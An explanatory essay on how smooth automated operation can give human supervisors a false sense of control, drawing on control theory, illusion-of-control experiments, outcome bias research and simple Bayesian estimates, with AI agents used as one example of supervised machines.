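# The illusion of control in human-machine systems: how smooth operation hides accumulating errors

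## Control, supervision and the quality of a decision

An illusion of control is a belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one really has. People who supervise capable machines are prone to a particular form of it. A pilot using autopilot, an engineer at a power grid's control desk, or a programmer who has given a job to an AI agent (an AI model that plans and carries out a multi-step task with little human input) sees steady readings and finished work. These supervisors naturally conclude that the decisions behind the work were sound, and that they could step in if the decisions were not. Both conclusions are often true, but steady readings alone are weak evidence for either, because a machine that corrects for trouble can produce the same readings whether the trouble is slight or almost more than the machine can handle.

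Some writers apply the phrase "illusion of control" to whole societies. *A Delusion of Control* (2024), for instance, calls the idea that people can fully control global networks of food, energy and finance a "dangerous optimism bias". A supervisor's illusion of control over a machine is narrower and easier to examine, since one can ask what a particular person could have done with a particular machine.

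### The feedback loop

Most machines that hold something steady do so by feedback. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* explains it with a household furnace and a thermostat. Someone chooses a setpoint, the desired temperature. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and a controller compares it with the setpoint. If the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve and the furnace burns until the room is slightly warmer than the setpoint. Then the furnace shuts off, heat leaks out through the walls and roof, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call the leak a disturbance, meaning anything that pushes the room away from the setpoint.

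The room temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity the system is meant to hold steady. The corrective effort is how hard the furnace has to work to hold it there, which can be measured as the share of time the furnace burns. University of Georgia's *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat* gives the example of a furnace that runs 27% of the time, a figure that depends on the temperature outside. The remaining 73% is the margin, the amount by which corrective effort can still increase before it reaches its limit. The textbook's rule that a furnace must produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day ensures that some margin remains even then.

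Suppose the wind tears some insulation off the roof. The furnace now runs 60% of the time, and 90% in a cold week, but the thermometer on the wall shows the same temperature as before. Anyone who looks only at the thermometer can tell that the control loop is working, but not how much spare capacity the furnace has left.

The same chapter has a model of a car's cruise control that puts numbers on this. In the model the car's speed in miles per hour is

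y = 10u − 5w

where u is the throttle angle in degrees and w is the slope of the road in per cent. Without feedback, the controller sets the throttle to suit the desired speed r on a level road (u = r/10) and leaves it there. The speed is then r − 5w, so each per cent of slope costs 5 mph. With feedback, the throttle depends on the gap between desired and actual speed, u = 10(r − y), and substituting this into the first equation gives

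y = (100r − 5w)/101

Each per cent of slope now lowers the speed by about 0.05 mph. Solving the same two equations for the throttle gives u = 10(r + 5w)/101, which rises with every per cent of slope, so the hill's effect now appears mainly in the throttle instead of on the speedometer. The table shows the results for a desired speed of 65 mph, with the added assumption that the throttle opens no further than 10 degrees.

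| Slope | Speed without feedback | Speed with feedback | Throttle with feedback | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 mph | 64.4 mph | 6.4° | 3.6° |
| 2% | 55 mph | 64.3 mph | 7.4° | 2.6° |
| 4% | 45 mph | 64.2 mph | 8.4° | 1.6° |
| 6% | 35 mph | 64.1 mph | 9.4° | 0.6° |
| 8% | 25 mph | 60.0 mph | 10.0° | 0° |

Between the level road and the 6% slope, the car with feedback slows by about a third of a mile per hour, too little for a driver to notice, but it uses up five-sixths of its throttle margin. The throttle reaches its stop at a slope of about 7.2%. Beyond that, each additional 1% of slope slows the car by the full 5 mph, as it would without feedback. The cruise control helps the driver all the way up to that limit, but a driver watching only the speed would have almost no warning of where the limit is.

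A control loop also holds steady only what its sensor measures, which may not be what matters to anyone. A thermostat near a lit fireplace will leave the study cold. The textbook retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor on a routine tour found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. Everyone got out just before the explosion. Automatic control is sometimes better than manual, as the textbook concludes, but an automatic controller with a badly placed sensor can make much the same mistake.

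### From acting to watching

In supervisory control, a machine does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, trace the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the manager gets back a summary of the results. The supervisor of an automated process repeats a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience. A later list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. That seems right, since a person can notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

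Supervising a machine is very different work from controlling it manually. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour as intermittent, where a manual operator's is continuous, and as depending more on thinking than on hand and eye. A driver holding a car at speed up a hill can feel the pedal going down, but a driver using cruise control sees a number that hardly moves. Manual operators learn how much corrective effort is needed by making the corrections themselves. After automation, somebody has to design a display for that information or the operator has to do without it.

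Summaries also have a drawback, because in a system with several layers the activity at one layer is mostly hidden from the others. Sheridan and Hennessy consider this efficient in normal operation but a serious obstacle in abnormal operation, when the supervisor has to work out what state the system is in. They also point out that the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, and so may not know whether the computer is checking its results against the world or just carrying out a list of commands. How closely the supervisor checks then depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how trustworthy it actually is. Supervisors waste hours on needless checks if they trust it too little and leave errors uncorrected if they trust it too much.

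People who work with AI agents seem to be moving the same way. Anthropic studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces some of the findings. New users tend to approve each action before the agent takes it. Experienced users more often let actions through automatically, but they also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The most trusting users let the agent run for more than forty minutes at a stretch, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Experienced users may interrupt more because they have learned where to look, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many faults they missed.

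### Outcome, execution and decision

When an automated job ends well, people tend to confuse three judgements. The first is that the outcome was good, meaning that people got what they wanted. The second is that the execution was competent, meaning that the people and machines involved carried out the plan properly. The third is that the decision was sound, meaning that the plan was a reasonable choice given what the decision-makers wanted and what they knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) offers four tests of a good decision, none of which is the result. The decision should fit the facts, fit the values of whoever makes it, be workable in practice, and leave room to change course when new information arrives.

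An invented example shows how control, supervision and the quality of a decision can differ. A museum has two boilers, and in December its manager decides to shut one down for the winter to save money. She does not check the long-range forecast, which gives a one-in-three chance of a cold spell in January, or whether the remaining boiler could keep the pipes from freezing in such a spell, which it could not. The technicians drain and isolate the second boiler without a fault. January is mild. The galleries stay at 20 degrees, the heating bill drops by a third, and nobody complains.

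The decision was bad despite the good outcome and excellent execution, because it ran a large risk of burst pipes for a modest saving and the manager had not found out about the risk. Nothing she normally looks at would reveal this, since the temperature chart is flat and the invoice is lower. She would have to compare two figures she never asked for, and after a mild winter she has no reason to ask, so she will probably do the same next December with more confidence.

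The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, similarly distinguishes failures of execution, which he calls slips and lapses, from mistakes, in which the actions go as intended but the plan is inadequate. To identify a mistake, Reason asks whether the intended actions achieved the desired outcome. If they did not, the plan was probably at fault. He acknowledges that good luck can rescue a bad plan, but his test starts from failure and so misses these plans, including the museum's. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, says a mistake is where "we do the wrong thing believing it to be right", which covers the museum case more easily.

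Outcomes still provide some evidence about the quality of a decision. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* states that better decisions lead to better outcomes on average. A manager who shut down a boiler every winter for thirty years would eventually learn from the results whether the decision was sound, but one mild January would provide very little evidence.

### Having control and feeling in control

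A person has control of a process if he or she can notice a departure from what should be happening, understand it, and correct it in time. An operator who sees and understands a fault but has no working switch, or reaches the switch too late, does not have control.

Research on AI oversight has identified much the same conditions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and hold that to be able to intervene, people must understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the causal influence to carry it out. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports a stricter list, which also requires overseers to be in command of themselves (neither drunk nor exhausted, for example) and to want to do the job properly. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, makes the requirement about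 time explicit. According to FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, it defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved".

Feeling in control is a belief about this ability, and psychologists have long distinguished the two. Skinner (1996), in *A guide to constructs of control*, reviewed more than a hundred terms and separated objective from subjective control. Thompson and Schlehofer, in *Perceived Control*, define personal control as a perception. The belief can be accurate, but experiments on felt control show that it can also persist after the ability is gone. Organisations can create the same gap through the way they design oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving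 them the means to prevent it. HSE tells companies assessing industrial risks not to assume that an operator will always be present, will detect the problem and will act at once.

### The going-sour accident

A small problem can grow when a supervisor wrongly feels in control. This can lead to what Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call a going-sour accident. A minor event sets off a situation from which people could in principle recover, but the people and the automation together make it dangerous through a series of actions, omissions, misreadings and miscommunications, none of which need look reckless. Airline crews in their studies seldom discovered a misunderstanding with the automation from the displays. They usually noticed it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled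 off, and by then there may be little time left to respond.

The idea came from research on operating rooms, where one case illustrates how a clinician can make a series of sensible corrections while misunderstanding the patient's condition. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, describe an elderly patient who needed urgent surgery for a blood clot in the arm. The patient's blood pressure was very high, at 210/120, so the anaesthetist gave a drug to lower it. Blood oxygen was low, and the anaesthetist tried one method after another until it rose. The pressure stayed high, so the anaesthetist gave a second drug, and within ten minutes the upper figure had fallen to 90, much further than intended. Each response suited the reading that prompted it. But the anaesthetist seems to have believed that the patient was carrying too much fluid, when an earlier diuretic and very high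 blood sugar had left too little. The surgeons removed the clot, and the patient survived. Tests later showed that the patient had suffered a heart attack in either the emergency room or the operating room, so one cannot say that the treatment caused it.

Woods and Sarter consider such accidents rare, because skilled people usually stop the progression and because several things have to go wrong together. They suggest recognising one by whether reviewers ask why nobody worked out what was happening when all the data was there. I would treat that test with some care, since hindsight can make almost any accident look avoidable.

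 Cook and Woods make a related point about the label "human error", which people apply after the fact, once they know how things ended.

Smooth operation can lead to an accident of this sort in several ways. First, the supervisor takes a good result as proof of their own influence, and then of their good judgement. Meanwhile, automatic correction hides a growing fault and uses up the safety margin. Errors that set off no alarm build up wherever nobody compares the work with an independent source, and supervisors who have met few errors check less and so find fewer. Instructions are carried out without anyone testing them, including the wrong ones. As the record of success lengthens, the organisation starts to see its remaining safety margins as waste and trims them.

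## How people judge how much control they have

Much of what psychologists know about the illusion of control comes from studies using lotteries, coins and dice. Nobody can influence these, so anyone who reports some control over them must be mistaken. The psychologist Ellen Langer, who coined the phrase, defined the illusion in *The Illusion of Control* (1975) as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. This differs slightly from believing that one has influence, because a person can also expect to win through luck, and it is not always clear which belief an experiment has measured.

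### Langer's lottery

In the best-known of the experiments, Langer sold lottery tickets at $1 each to 53 office workers. The tickets were cards with pictures of football players. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, give the details. Twenty-seven workers chose their own card, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card matched to one that somebody had chosen. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter asked the workers what they would charge to sell their tickets back. The choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Ten choosers and five of the others at first refused to sell at all, according to Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*

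The prize was the $53 that the workers had paid in, so each ticket was worth $1 on average. If the asking price depended only on the chance of winning, $8.67 would imply a chance of about 16%, but the real chance was under 2%.

Langer attributed the illusion of control to habits that people carry from games of skill into games of chance. In Bar-Hillel and Neter's illustration, someone who picks out tomatoes at a market can get better ones than the seller would have handed over. Picking a lottery ticket feels similar, so the buyer expects a better ticket. Langer identified four cues of skill that could have this effect: choice, active involvement, competition and familiarity.

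Another experiment tested the effect of involvement. Some participants learned the three numbers on their ticket over successive days, while others learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, the experimenter offered to swap each ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The gradual group was also more confident of winning. This result is more worrying than the asking prices because the people who kept their tickets turned down a better chance of winning.

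### Does choosing create the illusion?

People may ask a high price for a lottery ticket without expecting it to win, because they like the football player on it or dread selling a ticket that then wins. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave lottery tickets to 61 engineering students and offered each an expensive chocolate truffle to swap tickets with someone else in the class. Thirty-six refused, though only five of them thought their own ticket was more likely to win. When the researchers made a similar offer with pens, over 90% of students agreed to swap. Bar-Hillel and Neter attributed the difference to regret, which only the ticket swap could cause. The evidence for this is mixed, because students were no more willing to swap when they would never find out whether their old ticket had won.

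The main challenge to Langer came from Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* They expected the effect to be robust, registered their plans in advance, and ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In seven lottery experiments, people who chose their own numbers or colours felt no more likely to win than people who received them at random. In one of these, participants could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on a number from 1 to 6, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

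To test whether bets were sensitive enough to pick up a feeling of control, Klusowski and colleagues gave some participants real control. Choosers bet more than non-choosers only when they had that control. When all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, both groups bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10% for the number 1 to 60% for the number 6, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20.

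Klusowski and colleagues did find an apparent illusion of control when they asked for percentages. Participants chose or were given one of several identical boxes, one of which held a dollar, and estimated the chance that theirs was the winner. With three boxes, choosers said 35.6% on average and non-choosers 32.1%. The researchers argue that this difference arose because some people already favoured one of the boxes and choosing let them take it, not because choosing itself raised their estimates.

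A made-up case shows how this works. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 believe that the three boxes are equally likely to win, while 30 believe that the middle box has a 50% chance and the others 25% each. If everyone chooses, the 30 take the middle box, and the average estimate for one's own box is

0.7 × 33.3% + 0.3 × 50% = 38.3%

If the experimenter hands out boxes at random, the 30 people get the middle box only a third of the time, so their average estimate is 33.3%, like everyone else's. The groups differ by five percentage points even though nobody has changed their mind about any box.

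The two explanations make different predictions about the box that each person considers most likely to win. If choosing creates an illusion, the estimate for that box should be higher after a choice than before. In the last two experiments, it was not. In one, the average estimate was 39.9% among people who had yet to choose and 38.4% among people who had chosen. In the other, the averages were 38.0% and 37.3%. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. Of those who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave unequal odds, compared with 22.2% of those who had received one and 20.7% of those who had done neither. People who believed in things like horoscopes and people with gambling problems were more likely to give unequal odds.

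Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself changes very little, but they suspect that the new experiments may have refuted an oversimplified version of the theory. Real lottery players choose birthdays because they already think these numbers are special, and on this view choice is one of several things that can strengthen an existing belief that the game involves more than chance. Klusowski and colleagues also did not test Langer's other three cues.

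The evidence on active involvement is mixed. In *Click'n'Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto (2016) let participants control either how the uncertainty was resolved or which lottery they played, paid them according to the results, and found no illusion of control in either case. But *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* reports that people think whoever flips a coin has an unfair advantage, partly because they believe the flipper can influence how it lands. The British Psychological Society describes a pooled analysis of nine of these studies, in which losers thought the toss less fair when they had not flipped the coin themselves. So picking an option from a menu probably gives a supervisor no false sense of control, but turning a dial by hand might.

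### Early wins and long runs of success

Machines that work well give their supervisors a run of good results. In *Heads I Win, Tails It's Chance* (1975), Langer and Roth tested how such a run affects people's judgement of their own ability. They asked people to predict 30 coin tosses and fixed the results so that everyone was right 15 times. One group made ten of its correct predictions in the first half, another made ten in the second half, and a third had them spread throughout. People who did well early rated themselves better at predicting the tosses than the others did, remembered more correct predictions and expected to make more in future.

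Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the experiment online with 289 people, using the same sequences and the same five questions. The table compares the early-win group with the late-win group. The Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit a difference between the groups than no difference. The researchers had decided in advance to call the evidence decisive if the Bayes factor reached 10.

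| Question | Early-win average minus late-win average | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| How good are you at predicting? (0–100) | +6.0 | 1.1 |
| How well would you do if distracted? (0–100) | +8.1 | 3.4 |
| How much would you improve with practice? (0–100) | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| How many of the 30 did you get right? | +1.5 | 5.0 |
| How many of the next 100 would you get right? | +5.7 | 3.3 |

No question reached 10. The largest effect, about half a standard deviation, came from adding up all five answers, which the researchers decided to do after seeing the data. An earlier pooled estimate from four small studies was nearly twice as large. The question in the first row, which comes closest to measuring belief in one's own skill, also gave only faint evidence of an effect, although Langer and Roth had found one on it and two other questions. Eben and colleagues suggest that online participants may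 have assumed a program decided the result, whereas Langer and Roth's participants watched a real coin in the air and could imagine picking up some cue from it.

The effect is probably still real. In a companion paper, Eben and colleagues found it again in two experiments with about 600 people each, this time having planned to use the combined score. They also expected a sense of control to change how quickly people started the next round after a loss, but it made no difference, so a higher opinion of one's own ability does not necessarily change behavior.

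Wins may not have to come early to make people feel in control. In *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013) had 334 people play a football-themed gambling game with eight wins in 48 rounds. Players estimated their success rate and separately rated how far skill, practice and strategy explained their wins. They believed most in their own skill when wins became more frequent towards the end, perhaps because they thought they were learning. Four of five earlier experiments had pointed to a stronger effect from early wins, and the fifth to a stronger effect from late ones. Ejova and colleagues suspect that questions like Langer and Roth's partly measure memory, since people tend to remember the start of a sequence well.

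For a supervisor, the total number of successes may matter more than their order. Ejova and colleagues cite older experiments in which people pressed a button and judged how far it controlled a light. The more often the light came on, the more control people reported, even when the button had no effect on it. They would have needed to compare two frequencies:

control = P(good result if I act) − P(good result if I do not act)

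Suppose an operator adjusts a machine 200 times and gets a good result 196 times, or 98% of the time. If the machine would have produced good results 98% of the time without any adjustments, the operator has no control over the result. If it would have done so only 60% of the time, the adjustments add 38 percentage points. The operator's log is the same in both cases, and an operator who adjusts the machine every time never learns how often it would produce good results without adjustments. Expectations can make control even harder to judge. *Beyond mediation* (2025), an experiment with 150 psychology students, found that people's expectations of a treatment influenced their judgement of its effect both directly and through their behaviour during the test.

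### Errors in both directions

Experiments on pure chance are biased towards finding overestimation, because participants have no control and can only misjudge it by guessing too high. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, studied people who did have control and reported that those with a great deal of it underestimated it. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes one of their tasks, in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. They tended to overestimate their control when the click worked 0% or 15% of the time and to underestimate it when the click worked 85% of the time. When the click always worked, they judged their control correctly.

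The origin of these data is in question. On Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino report who handled the data in their joint papers, Don Moore states that Gino helped collect the data for all three studies and handled all the data files. Moore never had access to the raw data and is not sure whether the data needed to reproduce the published results are available. Zachariah Sharek provided no information. In an April 2024 update, Moore reports a direct replication of the second study, whose results "largely replicate" the original. The website's entry for this paper mentions no replication of the other two studies, so the paper on its own is weak support for a general rule.

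There is a separate reason to expect the same pattern. People who are unsure how much control they have are likely to fall back partly on a middling guess. Suppose that they give 60% of the weight to the true figure and 40% to a guess of 50%:

estimate = 0.6 × true control + 0.4 × 50%

Someone with 15% control would then estimate 29%, and someone with 85% would estimate 71%. People with little control can therefore overestimate it without any wish to feel powerful. Moore and Healy describe a similar pattern in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, where people overestimate their own performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. The formula fails for people with complete control, because it predicts that they would estimate only 80%. Perhaps they don't have to guess, since their clicks always work.

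People can also underestimate their control. In the blog post *Illusions of Control*, Moore argues that this leads them to give up on things they could change. A supervisor who wrongly thinks stepping in would be useless may leave a correctable fault alone.

### Partial control over a machine

Supervising a machine is more like playing poker than playing a lottery, because an operator with working controls has some real influence over the result. Poker players, sports bettors and stock traders overestimate their skill, as Clark and Wohl note, but they do have some, so they are wrong only about how much. Any error an operator makes is likewise about the amount of control. Lottery experiments cannot show how large that error will be, or even whether the operator's estimate will be too high or too low. The tendency to read good results as a sign of one's own influence does seem to carry over,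 because it depends on the results people see and not on the game being pure chance.

Real controls give an operator some chance to learn, just as Klusowski and colleagues' participants bet more when their choice mattered. But a control can feel effective even when it does nothing. Clark and Wohl describe slot machines with a button for stopping the reels. The machine has fixed the result by the time the player presses the button, yet many gamblers feel strongly that they caused the win. Clark and Wohl also describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide. Those who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas felt less anxious and had fewer panic symptoms, although the dial did not work. The false sense of control helped the patients, whose safety did not depend on the dial, but an operator could draw the same comfort from an emergency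 stop that acts too late.

An operator's control also varies with the type of fault. Suppose an operator can correct 95% of routine faults but only 10% of a rare kind that develops quickly, and that 99 in every 100 faults are routine. The operator's overall success rate is then about 94%. A cautious operator might allow for some luck and estimate 85%, which is too low for routine faults and more than eight times the true rate for the rare ones. Because so few faults are of the rare kind, the operator may work for years before discovering the overestimate.

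## What a good outcome says about a decision

Good results can mislead an operator about rare faults, but they still carry some information. We can work out how much with a few assumptions.

### Fifty smooth runs

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds without a person approving each one. A failure is a refund paid into the wrong account. The manager thinks the policy is equally likely to be safe, failing once in 1,000 refunds, or risky, failing once in 100. The agent then issues fifty refunds without a failure.

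Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in response to evidence, gives the new odds that the policy is safe:

new odds = old odds × P(fifty successes if safe) / P(fifty successes if risky)

A safe policy gets through fifty refunds without a failure 95.1% of the time (0.999^50), and a risky one does so 60.5% of the time (0.99^50). The first figure is about 1.6 times the second, so fifty successes should raise the manager's confidence that the policy is safe from 50% to 61%. This is weak evidence because a risky policy would probably have produced the same result.

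| Refunds without a failure | Factor in favour of "safe" | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 61% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 71% | 22% |
| 250 | 9.6 | 91% | 52% |
| 500 | 92 | 99% | 91% |

A manager who starts out suspicious needs to see almost 250 successes before the agent is as likely to be following the safe policy as the risky one. One failure would undo all of that evidence, because a failure is ten times as likely under the risky policy. The agent would need about 254 more successes to make up for it.

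The museum manager who shut down a boiler for the winter had even less evidence about her plan's risk. If the chance of a cold spell were one in three, her plan would succeed in two winters out of three. A plan with no risk would always succeed, so one mild January is 1.5 times as likely if the plan had no risk as if it had a one-in-three risk.

### The rule of three

Often nobody has two particular failure rates in mind. One can then ask how high the failure rate p could be without making a clean record of n runs very surprising. If "very surprising" means a chance of 5%, the answer comes from

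(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. After fifty refunds without a failure, the bound is 6%, or about one in 17. The shop would need 3,000 such refunds to lower the bound to one in 1,000.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule, as some were reporting no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. They took it from the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* The approximation works for more than about 30 runs. For shorter records, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 12% for the 24 space shuttle flights NASA completed before it lost Challenger.

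The bound is too cautious to be a good best guess. Suppose a hospital has used a new procedure fifty times without a complication, while the old one causes complications in 4% of patients. The rule of three puts the new procedure's upper bound at 6%, so a hospital that compared this with 4% would keep the old one. But if every complication rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after fifty uses without a complication is 1/52, or 1.9%, and the new procedure looks better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds in later decisions can backfire in this way.

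The same paper points out that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can produce conflicting estimates. Another common one gives an expected rate of 1.0% instead of 1.9%. The paper recommends stating what one already knows, for example from similar procedures elsewhere, and including it in the calculation. A short record is therefore of little use to a supervisor without other evidence about the machine.

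### When past runs are a poor guide

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the chance of failure stays the same, but often neither is true of the runs a supervisor sees. An agent that reads account numbers from a form will probably read fifty copies of the same form equally well, so fifty refunds on one form may amount to little more than one test. After a single successful test, the exact upper bound on the chance of failure is still 95%.

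Changed conditions are a worse problem, because more runs under the old conditions do not help. The car with cruise control could climb any number of 6% slopes without its record showing that an 8% slope would slow it down. A bound of 3/n applies only to the conditions of those n runs. A shop that changes its payment software should therefore treat much of its old record as evidence about a different system.

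The manager also has to know whether each run really succeeded. If customers report only one wrong payment in five, fifty refunds without a complaint favour the safe policy by a factor of just 1.09.

### Outcome bias

People who judge decisions do not usually make such calculations, and experiments suggest that they give outcomes too much weight. This tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time, is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by telling people everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, and then the result.

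In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the outcome was good. They gave equal ratings to nearly half of the pairs, partly because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

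A student might suspect that the physician knew more about the patient than the description revealed. This kind of suspicion is less likely with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In another experiment, 40 people rated choices on a scale from −30 to 30. In one set of cases, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300.

| Choice | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Won $300 | 7.5 |
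| Gamble | Won nothing | −6.5 |
| Take $200 | Would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| Take $200 | Would have won nothing | 15.1 |

Across all the gambles in the experiment, a win raised the rating by 9.9 points. The result changed the rating by 5.0 points even when the man had turned the gamble down.

Baron and Hershey's last experiment included cases in which the better decision had the worse outcome. The 111 students in a decision-making class Baron taught imagined a classmate choosing between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. A red card would win $20 for both of them. In two versions, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck had few reds, and made less sense after a red one. Yet when the classmate switched after a red card and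 won again, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. When the classmate switched after a black card and lost again, three became more willing and 12 less.

People seem to judge decisions by their outcomes even when they believe they shouldn't. In the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still rated successful decisions higher. The researchers suspected that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision, so that a death makes people give more weight to the 8% risk. Their data supported this explanation for only some types of decision, and it accounted for only part of the effect.

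### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure an effect well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, after registering their plans. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. On average, people rated a physician's decision to operate 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps equal 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations. The gaps in the original experiment were 0.53 and 0.21, but the change of design makes the results hard to compare.

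The larger effect may have other causes too. Before rating the decision, participants had to say whether the operation had succeeded, which probably brought the outcome to mind. Aiyer and colleagues also used only one scenario. No group rated the decision without learning the outcome, so it is unclear whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

The participants' explanations fit the idea that outcomes change which arguments people notice. Some objected that the patient, not the physician, should have made the choice. That objection applies equally whether or not the patient survives. But when a physician had decided, 29 of 175 people raised ethical concerns after a failure, compared with 16 of 177 after a success.

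Most participants also thought that outcomes *should* count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the four groups' average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they still rated the successful decision higher, by 0.64 standard deviations. For the majority, then, the higher ratings reflect a disagreement with decision analysts about what makes a decision good more than a mistake.

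### When outcomes are fair evidence

The majority have a point, and Baron and Hershey themselves make the best case for it. Outside the laboratory, judges seldom know everything the decision-maker knew. Suppose a reviewer cannot see the patients' notes, and a careful surgeon operates only when the risk of death is about 2%, while a careless one operates at 20%. A death is then ten times as likely under the careless surgeon, so it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision when a patient dies. Survival is much weaker evidence of a good decision, because it is only about 1.2 times as likely under the careful surgeon.

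Baron and Hershey note that judging decisions by their results makes particular sense when decision-makers have a motive to mislead the people who judge them. A contractor who wants to keep a contract will describe every decision as prudent, but will find it harder to misrepresent the results.

People can also learn about unknown risks from outcomes. Someone who draws a red card from a deck with an unknown mix of colors has reason to expect more red cards, which they would not have with an ordinary deck if the card were put back and the deck shuffled. Supervisors of new machines usually don't know the true failure rate, just as the person drawing doesn't know the mix of colors, so they should not ignore results.

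Learning from an outcome becomes a bias when the outcome gives the judge no new information, or when the judge gives it more weight than the probabilities justify. A reviewer who has the long-range forecast learns almost nothing about the museum manager's decision from the mild January that followed. Fifty smooth refunds should raise the shop manager's confidence from 50% to 61%, so complete confidence would be an overreaction. People overreact even when they can see that a result is pure luck. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants who had guessed more coin tosses correctly placed riskier bets on the next ones.

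Judging decisions by their outcomes is especially a problem when the decision is whether to check something, because a sensible check will often find nothing wrong. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, studied how auditors evaluate junior staff who look into a suspicious figure. The evaluators rewarded appropriate scepticism when it uncovered a misstatement and penalised it when it did not. This replicated an earlier result, and the researchers' attempt to reduce the effect failed. Staff who expect this have a reason to check less.

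### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but, by luck, did not. If the shop's agent sends a refund to the wrong account and the bank returns the money because that account happens to be closed, nobody loses anything. The manager can count the refund as a success or a warning.

Counting near misses as well as failures can reverse the conclusion a manager draws from a record. Suppose that near misses are ten times as common as failures under either policy, so that they make up 1% of refunds if the policy is safe and 10% if it is risky. Fifty refunds with no failures or near misses are about 195 times as likely under the safe policy, but fifty with no failures and five near misses are nearly 900 times as likely under the risky one. A manager who counts only failures will see the same clean record in both cases and conclude that it is 1.6 times as likely under the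 safe policy.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed mission or a near miss. They rated the near-miss manager similarly to the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so the raters were rewarding luck and missing a chance to ask what had nearly gone wrong.

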